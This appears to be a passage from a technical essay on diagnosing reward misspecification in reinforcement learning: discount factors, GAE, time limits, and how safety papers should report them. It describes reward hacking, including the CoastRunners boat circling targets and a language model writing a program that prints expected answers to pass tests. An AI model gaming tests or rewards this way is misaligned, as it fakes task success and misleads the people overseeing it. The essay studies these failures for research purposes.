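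These returns are undiscounted, although nearly all of the publications used discounting in training, so the results apply to the rewards as written. Discounting could make some of these rewards worse. For example, if a car earns reward for progress along the way and receives a penalty for crashing at the end, discounting shrinks the penalty more than the reward for progress.

Readers could seldom have made these calculations themselves, because nine of the ten publications did not fully specify the task. Of the eight that used shaping rewards, only three reported the trained agent's return. Knox and colleagues point out that readers of the other five could not tell how much of the frequent collisions was due to poor optimisation and how much to the reward. They recommend defining shaping rewards separately from the true reward and reporting the return under each.

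### What OpenAI compared in CoastRunners

A well-known case of reward misspecification comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, and the agent did not need to finish the race to earn points.

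OpenAI says that its agent scored 20% more on average than human players, and that the agent's strategy scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally. If the second statement is true, the ranking claim holds for the game's score. But OpenAI gives no score for a completed course and does not explain how it found the maximum.

We cannot use the 20% figure to work out what the intended behaviour would score under the training reward, because OpenAI does not state how many people played, what instructions they had or whether they finished. Players who were trying to win the race may have ignored targets they could have hit on the way. The post also leaves out the discount factor and any changes the training code made to the points.

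The diagnosis is probably still right, because an agent can keep scoring from reappearing targets for as long as the episode lasts. An upper limit on the points available in a normal race, perhaps from a count of the targets, would have let readers check the diagnosis without a skilled player.

### Comparing more than two behaviours

The order of other behaviours can matter while an agent is still learning, as the pit and the pacing did. The *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, measures how well a reward agrees with a person about a whole set of trajectories. The person ranks them, and the reward ranks the same ones by their discounted return. The coefficient is

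(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

Their example uses the driving returns above (10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash) and adds a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking and people's ranking agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

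The same calculation works for the gridworld. If a person ranks the goal first, pacing second and the pit last, the coefficient is 1 with the pit's reward at −10, about 0.33 at +5 and about −0.33 at +20. It falls from 1 to 0.33 because the +5 edit puts the pit above pacing, which reverses the person's order for the two bad behaviours.

A coefficient below 1 therefore does not mean that the reward ranks a failure first, though even a high coefficient does not rule this out. If a reward orders ten trajectories correctly except that it swaps the top two, 44 of the 45 pairs agree and the coefficient is about 0.96, but the reward still ranks another behaviour above the best one. Authors who report the coefficient should also report the intended-behaviour score.

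The coefficient depends on both the reward and the discount factor. With the pit at +9, it is −0.33 at the training discount but would be 0.33 without discounting. Papers that report the coefficient should therefore also report the discount factor.

The choice of trajectories also matters, because a set of similar ones may miss errors in how the reward scores others. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a version of the food-and-water gridworld that Booth and colleagues used, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. On average, participants picked the function that trained better agents 93% of the time when they saw the coefficients and 65% when they saw only the rewards.

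Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 other practitioners the harder job of setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns of 15 pairs of trajectories and which trajectory in each pair an expert preferred. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's rewards. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), and with groups this small the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

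Both studies judged the rewards by training agents on them, as in the rollout method, so a reward may have done better because it was easier to learn from. The gridworld study reduced this risk by averaging over three algorithms, several settings and ten seeds. Its results are good evidence that the coefficient helps people choose useful rewards, but weaker evidence that it detects misspecification.

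### When both behaviours earn the same

Suppose a language model learns to write programs and gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test. A genuine solution and a program that merely prints the expected answers both earn 1, so the reward does not rank one above the other.

When the shortcut and the intended behaviour earn the same reward, what the model learns depends on the algorithm and the initial model. If the initial model produces the shortcut more often than real solutions, training reinforces the shortcut more often. GRPO can't correct this, because two answers with the same score in the same group get the same advantage. Behaviours that tie in undiscounted return may also differ once rewards are discounted.

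Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this pair of programs does not make the reward hackable, because the two rewards would have to rank the programs in strictly opposite orders and the training reward scores them equally. The ranking claim also fails, so by the strict definitions the shortcut is an algorithmic artifact. But changing the algorithm would be a fragile fix, and the obvious one is to add tests that the shortcut fails. Authors should report the tie itself, because blaming only the reward or only the algorithm would hide part of the cause.

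To claim that two behaviours earn the same reward, authors should decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Overlapping confidence intervals for the two rewards are not enough, because with too few episodes the intervals for any two behaviours can overlap.

Ties may explain some failures that look like clear misspecification. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk and crawl. Nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. To check whether reinforcement learning was merely finding strange policies, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable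 reward.

This test is useful because the scripted controllers show that odd behaviour earns a high reward regardless of the learning algorithm. But the researchers did not score a natural walk. The walking reward depends on upright posture, a speed near one metre per second and low effort, so a good natural walk might earn as much as the hop, or more. Until someone scores one, the evidence supports saying that strange gaits can earn a high reward, but not that they earn more than natural ones.

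### When a good demonstration is hard to get

Demonstrators are often clumsy, and a clumsy demonstration understates the return the intended behaviour can achieve. In the gridworld with the pit at +5, a person who took 16 steps to reach the goal would get a discounted return of 3.56. The pit's return is 4.00, so the reward would appear to favour it, although the eight-step path to the goal returns 6.38. The authors would see that something was wrong from the undiscounted returns, which are 8.5 for the 16-step path and 4.7 for the pit.

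If even a weak demonstration of the intended behaviour scores higher than the failure, this is conclusive evidence that the reward ranks the intended behaviour above the failure, since a better demonstration would only widen the gap. A demonstration that scores lower proves little by itself because it may just be a poor example, so authors should look for a better one before blaming the reward. They can use the best of several demonstrators, or start an agent from the demonstration and train it further on the same reward, provided they check that it still does the task as intended. If the failure still scores higher, they should report how hard they searched.

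When nobody can demonstrate the task, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the failed trajectory as little as possible to remove the undesirable part. If the original gets more reward than the edited version, the reward probably contains a loophole. For a boat that circles three targets, the edited version might leave the lagoon after one lap and continue along the course. The edited trajectory has to be possible in the environment, and researchers need to recompute everything that happens after the change.

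An upper bound on the intended behaviour's score may also be enough. If the intended behaviour could never earn more than 50 points and the failure earned 80, the reward ranks the failure higher, and authors can show this without performing the task. Authors who have no demonstration, edited trajectory or bound should say that they have not tested the ranking claim.

### Learned reward models

Many language models train on a reward predicted by another neural network, which learned from human judgments. Authors can score a reference answer with that network as easily as with a program, but the score is harder to interpret because the network can be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. If it learned from answers written by language models, it may give an expert's answer a lower score because the style is unfamiliar.

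The low score is still the reward the agent would have received for that answer, but one unusual reference answer may not show how the reward network scores correct answers in general. Authors should score several correct answers, including some sampled from the model under training, and have people compare the same answers with the failure. If people prefer the correct answers and the network scores the failure higher, the learned reward is misspecified. If people also prefer the failure, the authors should reconsider what behaviour they intended or whether their judges could see the problem. If the reward network changes during training, authors should report which version produced each score.

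*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tries to explain a reward network's scores by highlighting the parts of an input that most affect the predicted reward, and by changing the input to see how the prediction responds. Applying the same approach to a reference answer could show whether its score depends on content or style.

Researchers can also compare the learned reward directly with a trusted one. EPIC, a method from Gleave and colleagues, removes the effect of shaping from both rewards and measures how well they correlate over a chosen set of transitions (single steps from one state to the next). A small EPIC distance guarantees that the best policy under one reward also does well under the other. The guarantee weakens as the policies' own transitions become rarer in the chosen set, and it disappears if some are missing. EPIC also needs a trusted reward, which researchers seldom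 have outside benchmarks.

A learned reward may give meaningless values for transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore evaluates learned rewards only on transitions that are approximately possible in the physical environment. The same precaution applies to the intended-behaviour score, because a robot trajectory drawn by hand may pass through positions the robot cannot reach. The reward model's score for that trajectory would then provide little information about the behaviour the designers wanted.

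## Reporting the discount factor and the advantage estimator

An intended-behaviour score depends on the discount factor as well as the reward, so readers need to know its value. Over an endless episode, the discount weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), known as the *effective horizon*. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. Rewards beyond the horizon still carry about a third of the total weight, but a distant reward has to be large to compete with a near one. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so students who try this setting in Jueng's gridworld tool see high values only in the cells next to the goal.

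### One gridworld at several discount factors

In Jueng's gridworld with the pit at +5, the goal has the higher return at the training discount of 0.95, so the discount does not explain why the agents ended in a pit. At γ = 0.8 it would, because the goal is eight steps away and the pit only four:

pit: 5 × 0.8³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²) ≈ 2.32

goal: 10 × 0.8⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8⁶) ≈ 1.70

The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.854. The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors and for a pit worth +9.

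| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Pit at +5 | Pit at +9 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 2.32 | 4.36 | 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 4.00 | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 4.41 | 8.18 | 8.02 |
| 1 | unlimited | 4.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |

An agent may not wait for the larger reward even if its effective horizon is longer than the task. With the pit at +9, the goal gives the higher return only when γ exceeds about 0.984, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 64 steps for an eight-step walk. Authors therefore have to compute both returns instead of only quoting the horizon.

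Reported returns also have to use the discount factor from training. Suppose Jueng's runs had used γ = 0.8 and the paper had reported only the undiscounted returns, 9.3 for the goal and 4.7 for the pit at +5. Readers would have ruled out the reward and probably blamed exploration, even though the discount factor made the pit the best choice. But a reader who assumed γ = 0.8 for the actual runs would wrongly blame the discount factor for a failure of exploration.

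### Swimmer

A well-documented case of this confusion comes from Swimmer, a standard benchmark in which a simulated creature made of three sticks swims by bending its two joints. The reward at each step is its forward speed, measured at the neck, and the score is the undiscounted sum of these rewards over 1,000 steps. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux et al., 2022) lists a dozen papers with poor results from reinforcement learning. Scores barely reached 100, and agents often got stuck around 40. Evolutionary methods, which judge a whole policy by its total score, easily passed 300, and the best published result from a direct search over policies was 362. The reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore seemed to be at fault.

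Franceschetti and colleagues found that the best creatures swam like snakes for the whole episode. The poor ones threw their tails forward, which produced a burst of speed at the neck, and then moved slowly or got stuck. The usual discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, a tenth of the episode, and multiplies the final step's reward by about 0.00004. When they added up the discounted rewards, the early burst was worth more than steady swimming at γ = 0.99 and less at γ = 0.99999.

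They then trained four standard algorithms (TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC) with γ = 0.9999. All four scored above 300, although two were somewhat unstable. The low scores came from earlier papers, and all the new learning curves use γ = 0.9999, so other settings may account for part of the improvement. The comparison of discounted returns is stronger evidence because it shows, without retraining, which behaviour each discount factor favours.

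Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) had already written in *Policy Evaluation Networks* that discounting makes Swimmer agents sacrifice long-term gains. They trained a network to predict a policy's undiscounted return and used it to improve five policies. The best reached a return of around 250, well above published scores for three common algorithms. Their method differed from those algorithms in many other ways, so the result could not isolate the effect of the discount factor.

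Changing the reward also removes the failure. A 2019 paper moved the speed sensor from the neck to the head, so that throwing the tail forward no longer produces much of a burst in measured speed. The original reward gave a good swimmer about three times the undiscounted return of a poor one, but a researcher who tried only this fix could easily have concluded that that reward was misspecified.

### The discount that most code leaves out

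Franceschetti and colleagues conclude that the agents had found the best behaviour for the discounted return, which is what the algorithms were set up to maximise. Their calculation supports the claim about Swimmer, but most policy-gradient code does not follow the gradient of the discounted return. That gradient is

∇J_γ(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ].

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and J_γ for its expected discounted return. The term ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken at step t, so moving θ in that direction makes the action more likely. Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the expected discounted return from that step onward.

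The discount factor acts in two places. Inside Q_γ, it shrinks the rewards that follow an action. The *outer discount*, γᵗ, shrinks the influence of decisions made late in the episode. Most implementations keep the discount inside Q_γ and drop the outer one, which gives

E[ Σₜ ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ].

With the outer discount, the agent would learn very little from the later part of a long episode, which is a practical reason to drop it. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would get a weight of about 0.007.

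In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) prove that the common update, which omits the outer discount, need not be the gradient of any function. A revision from October 2026 corrects and clarifies some of the mathematics but keeps the main result. Their proof uses an agent that makes at most two choices and earns a reward of 1 only if it picks action a₁ both times. The agent picks a₁ with probability p₁ at the first choice and p₂ at the second, and these probabilities depend on separate parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The common update changes θ₁ in proportion to γp₁′p₂ and θ₂ in proportion to p₁p₂′, where p₁′ and p₂′ are the derivatives of p₁ and p₂ with respect to their own parameters.

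If this were the gradient of some smooth function, the derivative of the θ₁ part with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the θ₂ part with respect to θ₁. These derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′ respectively, which differ whenever γ is below 1. Restoring the outer discount multiplies the θ₂ part by γ and makes the two derivatives equal.

The mismatch does no harm here, since both parts are positive and the agent learns to pick a₁ both times. But Nota and Thomas give another example in which the common update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent again makes two choices, but a single parameter sets the probability p of picking a₁ in both. The first choice gives +1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. The second gives −2 for a₁ and +2 for a₂, followed by a final reward of +100 after a₁ or −100 after a₂. Always picking a₁ therefore returns 99, and always picking a₂ returns −99.

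At γ = 0, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. The expected update from the first choice is 2p(1 − p), which favours a₁. The update from the second is −4p(1 − p), which favours a₂ because it excludes the ±100 that follows. The sum is −2p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the agent learns to pick a₂ every time. Its discounted return approaches −1 and its undiscounted return −99, both the lowest possible. With the outer discount, only the first choice would count at γ = 0, and the agent would learn to pick a₁.

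An intended-behaviour score would not reveal this cause. Always picking a₁ gives the higher return with or without discounting, so neither the reward nor the discount factor favours the failure. The calculation uses exact expected updates, so exploration and noise did not cause the failure either, though a reader might blame them.

The example depends on an unrealistic discount factor of 0. In general the update is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p), so any discount factor above 0.01 would lead this agent to a₁. Nota and Thomas say that longer tasks can have the same problem at 0.99 or higher. For example, suppose the second choice comes 100 steps into the episode and the ±100 arrives 500 steps after that. At γ = 0.99 the common update again favours a₂, although a₁ still has the higher return both with and without discounting.

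The example also needs one parameter to control both choices. Nota and Thomas point out that neural networks share parameters between states in this way, but do not show the failure in a trained network.

More reassuringly, Nota (2022) shows in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* that the common update equals the gradient of the undiscounted return plus an error of at most (1 − γ) times a constant. If γ rises toward 1 quickly enough as the learning rate falls, training approaches a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero. That point may not be the best policy, and the proof assumes a smoothness condition that Nota says standard neural networks rarely meet. The constant also grows with the number of states and the largest possible return, so in a big environment the error could be large even at γ = 0.99.

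### What the algorithm papers disclosed

Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library: A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. They read each paper and its pseudocode and compared several public implementations. All eight algorithms omitted the outer discount, but only one of the papers acknowledged the omission. The A3C and ACKTR papers wrongly presented the common update as the gradient of a discounted return. Citing one of these papers for an algorithm therefore doesn't necessarily tell readers which update a study used.

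The theorem covers an update that uses episodes from the current policy and exact values for Q_γ, so it does not carry over directly to the complete algorithms. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions and learns from stored experience. TRPO rescales the gradient. PPO improves an objective built from one batch of episodes. That objective has a gradient, but it changes with each batch. Nota and Thomas also acknowledge that algorithms without the outer discount work well in practice and that nobody has fully explained why.

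*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) suggests two explanations for the mismatch, depending on the goal. If the goal is the undiscounted return, discounting in the critic adds some bias but lowers variance and gives values that a network can represent more easily. If the goal is the discounted return, dropping the outer discount acts like an auxiliary task, an extra learning problem alongside the main one. The code can be the same in both cases, so authors need to state which return they wanted to maximise.

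The issue disappears at γ = 1, because every power of γ is then 1. Language models are usually trained with this setting, but their training often has another parameter that limits how far back credit from a reward extends.

### Generalised advantage estimation

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) is a common way for PPO to estimate advantages. It starts from the critic's one-step errors,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

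where V is the critic's prediction. Each δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic expected. GAE adds them up with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate uses one reward and relies on the critic for everything after it. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the full return minus V(sₜ). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models, gives λ = 0.95 as a common default.

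The mug robot example shows what λ does when the critic is wrong. Suppose γ = 1 and the robot chooses the sink and the table equally often. An accurate critic predicts 7 in the hall and 10 everywhere on the way to the sink. The first step toward the sink then has δ = 3 and every later step has δ = 0, so the first step's estimated advantage is 3 for any λ.

Now suppose the critic predicts 0 everywhere. On a walk to the sink, δ is 10 at the tenth step and 0 at every other step, so the first step's estimated advantage is 10λ⁹. That is 10 at λ = 1, about 6.3 at 0.95 and about 3.9 at 0.9. The estimate for using the table is 4 at any λ. If λ is below about 0.903, the updates favour the table, even though γ = 1 and the sink earns more reward. With this critic, λ has the same effect on these estimates as a discount factor.

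The problem shrinks as the critic learns from successful walks, but the robot may stop making those walks before the critic has learned enough. So an agent can behave as if it were short-sighted even when the paper correctly reports "no discounting".

A high λ reduces the critic's influence but adds noise. Suppose γ = 1 and each δ carries independent noise of the same size. For the first token of a 1,000-token answer, the advantage estimate would have 1,000 times the variance of a single δ at λ = 1, but only about 10 times at λ = 0.95. The lower λ also gives the final reward less weight in the estimates for earlier tokens. Its weight is about 36% for a token 20 places before the end and below 1% for one 90 places before. Most tokens in a long answer are therefore trained almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

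### Does PPO favour long wrong answers?

Language models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the tendency to PPO's loss, the quantity that the optimiser reduces, and not to any need for longer reasoning. They consider an answer of T tokens that receives a reward r only at the end, with γ = 1 and λ below 1. Let R be r minus the critic's prediction just before the last token. If the critic's predictions change little from one token to the next, the average loss per token is roughly proportional to

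−R / (T(1 − λ)).

For a wrong answer with R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Because longer wrong answers have a lower loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours them. When R is positive, shorter answers have the lower loss.

They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5. As the answers grew longer during training, the loss fell.

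A statement about average loss does not show that training favors longer answers. PPO changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the model has already written, and it cannot make those answers longer. The relevant question is whether the update makes the model less likely to stop. The correlation in the experiment does not settle this, because dividing by a larger T lowers the loss whatever made the answers longer. The same curves could appear even if the loss had not caused the growth.

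A different calculation better supports their conclusion. Suppose the critic predicts −0.3 at every token, although every answer earns −0.5. Stopping now has an estimated advantage of −0.2. Writing 20 more tokens before stopping delays that shortfall, and GAE shrinks it to −0.2 × 0.95²⁰, or about −0.07. Continuing therefore has a higher estimated advantage than stopping, and the update makes longer answers more likely. If the critic predicts −0.7 instead, the signs reverse and the update makes shorter answers more likely.

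The preference disappears if the critic correctly predicts −0.5, because every advantage is then 0. It also disappears at λ = 1 if the critic makes the same prediction at every token, because stopping and continuing then get the same estimate. So the preference requires a critic that is too optimistic about the wrong answers, as well as λ below 1 and a negative reward.

Fatemi and colleagues assume that the critic is optimistic. They argue that it starts near 0 and that a penalty for moving away from its previous predictions keeps it between 0 and the true return. But those previous predictions also change with each update. In a simple model with squared penalties, each update closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so the critic eventually reaches the true return. The optimism may last long enough to affect training, but measuring the critic's error would be better than assuming its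 sign.

The experiment is still useful because a constant reward at γ = 1 cannot favour longer answers, so if the growth in length is repeatable, it must come from the algorithm or its settings. But Fatemi and colleagues describe no repeats with other seeds, and their runs at λ = 1 are not a clean comparison. On unsolvable problems, the critic's training targets grew exponentially from around step 100, while the reward stayed at −0.5. They blame λ = 1 for this, but at γ = 1 and λ = 1 the critic's predictions cancel and the target for every token is simply the final reward. Something else in the training setup probably made the targets grow.

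Their results from training on problems that the model sometimes solved have another explanation. Accuracy rose and answers got shorter, but the model's correct answers were already much shorter than its wrong ones, averaging 3,518 tokens against 11,519 on the MATH500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers would shorten the average even without GAE. GRPO, which has no critic, showed the same pattern.

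Other studies also suggest that λ is only one of several causes. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with an algorithm that sums later rewards at γ = 1 instead of using GAE. The average answer still grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens over 1,000 training steps. Puzzle accuracy rose greatly, so the extra reasoning may have helped, although Xie and colleagues caution that longer answers are not always better.

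With GAE, answers can also get shorter. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that PPO with λ = 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model made answers much shorter at the start of training, and accuracy on a mathematics competition also fell. It attributes the failure to bias in the critic. *VAPO* (2025) explains that a reward model is a poor starting point for a critic because the two have different objectives. It instead trains the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins. It also recommends λ = 1 for the critic's targets, as in the earlier method VC-PPO, which kept λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

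These findings support the view that critic errors affect length, but they don't show that negative rewards always produce longer answers. A paper that blames the reward or PPO for rambling answers should therefore report the critic's error.

Discounting can make the training objective itself favor longer wrong answers. At γ = 0.9999, a wrong answer with a reward of −0.5 has a discounted return of about −0.45 if it ends after 1,000 tokens and −0.18 if it ends after 10,000. Comparing the two returns at the training discount would reveal this. At γ = 1, both answers have a return of −0.5, so any preference between them must have another cause.

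### What to disclose

A safety paper that attributes a failure to the reward should report:

- the discount factor γ, and any schedule that changed it during training;
- λ, with separate values for the policy and the critic if they differ;
- whether the policy update includes the outer discount γᵗ;
- the critic's error on the intended behaviour and on the failure;
- the discount factor used in every reported evaluation.

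Published code or logs can confirm some of these settings. For a Q-learning agent, Jueng's tool records each step's reward, the highest action value in the next state, and the target for the update. On a step that does not end the episode, γ is the target minus the reward, divided by that action value. For a policy-gradient algorithm with γ below 1, authors should check whether the code multiplies each step's loss by γᵗ. Naming the algorithm is not enough to tell readers this, as the review by Nota and Thomas shows.

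The critic's error takes more work to measure. Authors can take states along the intended behaviour and along the failure, let the policy continue from each state several times, and compare the average return with the critic's prediction. They should not compare the prediction with the demonstration's return, because the critic predicts the current policy's return. If a completed walk to the sink earns 10 but the robot drops nine mugs in ten on the way, the average return of heading there is 1, and a critic that predicts 1 is correct.

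Authors should measure the critic's error at several points in training, since a critic that is accurate at the end may have skewed the policy updates earlier. They should also report whether the critic's predictions were too high or too low, because the direction of the error can determine which behaviour an update reinforces. An average over the training batch can hide large errors on the intended behaviour if the agent rarely attempts it.

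Evaluation often uses a different discount factor from training. The Swimmer papers, for example, trained agents with discounting but scored them by an undiscounted sum of rewards. This is reasonable if the designers care about the undiscounted score, but a low score then does not show whether the training objective favoured the failure.

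## Reporting how training episodes end

A time limit can make an agent short-sighted, much as a low discount factor can. Most training code stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm then has to assign some value to the rewards that would have followed. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard programming interface for environments, which distinguishes *termination* from *truncation*. An episode terminates because of the state the agent has reached, for example when the mug robot drops the mug. Truncation means that time ran out although the episode could have continued.

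### What the algorithm assumes after the last step

The distinction matters because it changes the target that the critic learns to predict. When an agent receives a reward r and moves to state s′, the one-step target is

r, if the episode terminated there;

r + γV(s′), if the episode continued or a time limit cut it off.

When an episode truly ends, no more rewards follow, so the return from the final step is just that step's reward, r. If the episode is cut off instead, the critic's prediction V(s′) replaces the rewards that would have followed.

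Suppose a simulated walker earns 1 per step while it stays upright, and γ = 0.99. If it never falls, its discounted return is 100, so the correct target when a time limit cuts off the episode is 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100. Code that treats the cut-off as a termination uses a target of 1, as if the walker had fallen over. If the walker cannot observe the time, the same state has a target of about 100 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the limit, and the critic learns a value between the two.

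Gym, the OpenAI interface that Gymnasium replaced, did not clearly separate episodes that terminate from episodes that are cut off, and some current software still doesn't. Zehnder (2026) notes in *rl-triton* that the training library PufferLib has a single flag for both and no way to supply a prediction at a cut-off. Code that does bootstrap can still use the wrong state, because training data often holds episodes back to back, so the state stored after a cut-off belongs to the next episode. Code must also predict the remaining rewards when a batch stops partway through an episode.

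### One reward, three behaviours

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning agents in a gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1 and staying put costs nothing. Episodes start in a random cell and stop after three steps. The reward was the same for all three agents, but their behaviour differed:

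| How the code treats the limit | Agent observes the remaining time | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| As a termination | No | Heads for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| As a termination | Yes | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| As a cut-off, with bootstrapping | No | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

For the first agent, Pardo and colleagues calculate that the update for a move between ordinary cells includes the next cell's predicted value only two-thirds of the time. The value of a cell is therefore −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × v, where v is the value of the next cell on the route. Mishandling the time limit in effect lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66.

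Suppose a cell is one step from the smaller goal and five from the larger. From there, the smaller goal is worth 19. The larger goal is worth only about 6.9 by the same formula, but about 43.1 with correct bootstrapping. Although no episode is long enough to cover all five steps, some start beside the larger goal, and bootstrapping passes that goal's value back from cell to cell.

The original reward already favoured the larger goal by a wide margin. An observer who saw the first agent settle for 20 might still conclude that the designers had set the larger reward too low, and raising it would probably help.

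### Limits that belong to the task

The third agent is right only if the three-step limit was there for convenience. If the limit is part of the task, the second agent behaves optimally. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend treating a limit that belongs to the task as a termination and letting the agent observe the remaining time. They recommend bootstrapping when the limit only gives the agent more varied experience.

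Towers and colleagues describe a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car may cross the line heading for a crash, because nothing after the line counts. If it is a truncation, the car should drive as though the race will go on. Authors can decide which kind of limit they have by asking whether they would mind a crash one step after it. They should not rely on the software's label, because Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper reports a truncation whatever the limit is for.

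When Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on the Hopper benchmark with 300-step episodes and included the remaining time in the agent's observations, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The dive gains distance, so it makes sense if only those 300 steps count, but it is a failure if the designers want a robot that keeps moving. Preventing the dive did not require changing the reward. An agent trained on 200-step episodes, with bootstrapping at the time limit, hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

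A PPO agent trained with γ = 1 and unable to observe the time learned to stand still on Hopper and collect the bonus for staying alive. Without discounting, the returns from similar-looking states vary greatly with the time left in the episode, and Pardo and colleagues found that this badly destabilised training.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, produced a similar failure by changing the reward. When they raised a two-legged walker's survival bonus from 1 to 5, it balanced but never stepped forward. Walking probably still earns the most reward, because a walker that moves forward without falling gets the same bonus plus a reward for speed. Reda and colleagues call standing still a local minimum, meaning small changes to the behaviour make it worse although a better behaviour exists.

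Observing the time can make an agent take more risks. In another of Pardo's tasks, a car in a queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of causing a crash. The agent receives 1 at the exit and nothing otherwise, so running out of time is as bad as crashing. Agents that observed the time learned to choose between the two actions based on how much time was left. If such an agent crashes near the deadline, readers need to know the time limit as well as the reward to explain the crash.

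Mishandled time limits often do more harm as agents improve, because agents that stop falling reach the limit more often. Pardo and colleagues found that on some tasks standard PPO kept pace with the time-aware version and then leveled off. Reda and colleagues tested TD3 instead, with ten runs per setting, and found that bootstrapping at the limit helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the limit more readily. They add that papers often overlook this choice or fail to document it.

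Treating a time limit as a terminal state can also distort conclusions about other hyperparameters. An earlier study had found that storing more past experience slowed learning in a gridworld with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result over 30 seeds. When they then bootstrapped at the limit, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

### A limit that puts the goal out of reach

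Suppose the pit in Jueng's gridworld is set at +5, and the training code stops every episode after seven steps, one short of the goal, and treats the cutoff as a termination. An agent walking toward the goal then collects only seven penalties of 0.1, for a return of −0.7, or about −0.60 after discounting. The pit still returns 4.7, or 4.00 after discounting, so it becomes the best outcome even though the reward and discount factor are unchanged.

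Bootstrapping helps only if the critic has learned about the goal. After seven steps the agent is one step away, where an accurate critic would predict 10. The estimated return is then −0.60 + 0.95⁷ × 10, or 6.38, the same as for the full walk. But if every episode starts in the same corner, no agent ever reaches the goal, and the critic gets no data that would move its prediction toward 10. The prediction would have to exceed about 6.6 for the walk to have a higher estimated return than the pit. Starting some episodes closer to the goal would provide the missing data.

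Authors should compute the intended-behaviour score both with and without the training limit, because a score that ignores the limit would still rank reaching the goal first, even if the limit is too short for agents to get there. Such a limit cannot explain Jueng's own results, assuming that all the runs had the same limit, because agents reached the goal when the pit was worth −10.

### Imitation agents that refuse to finish

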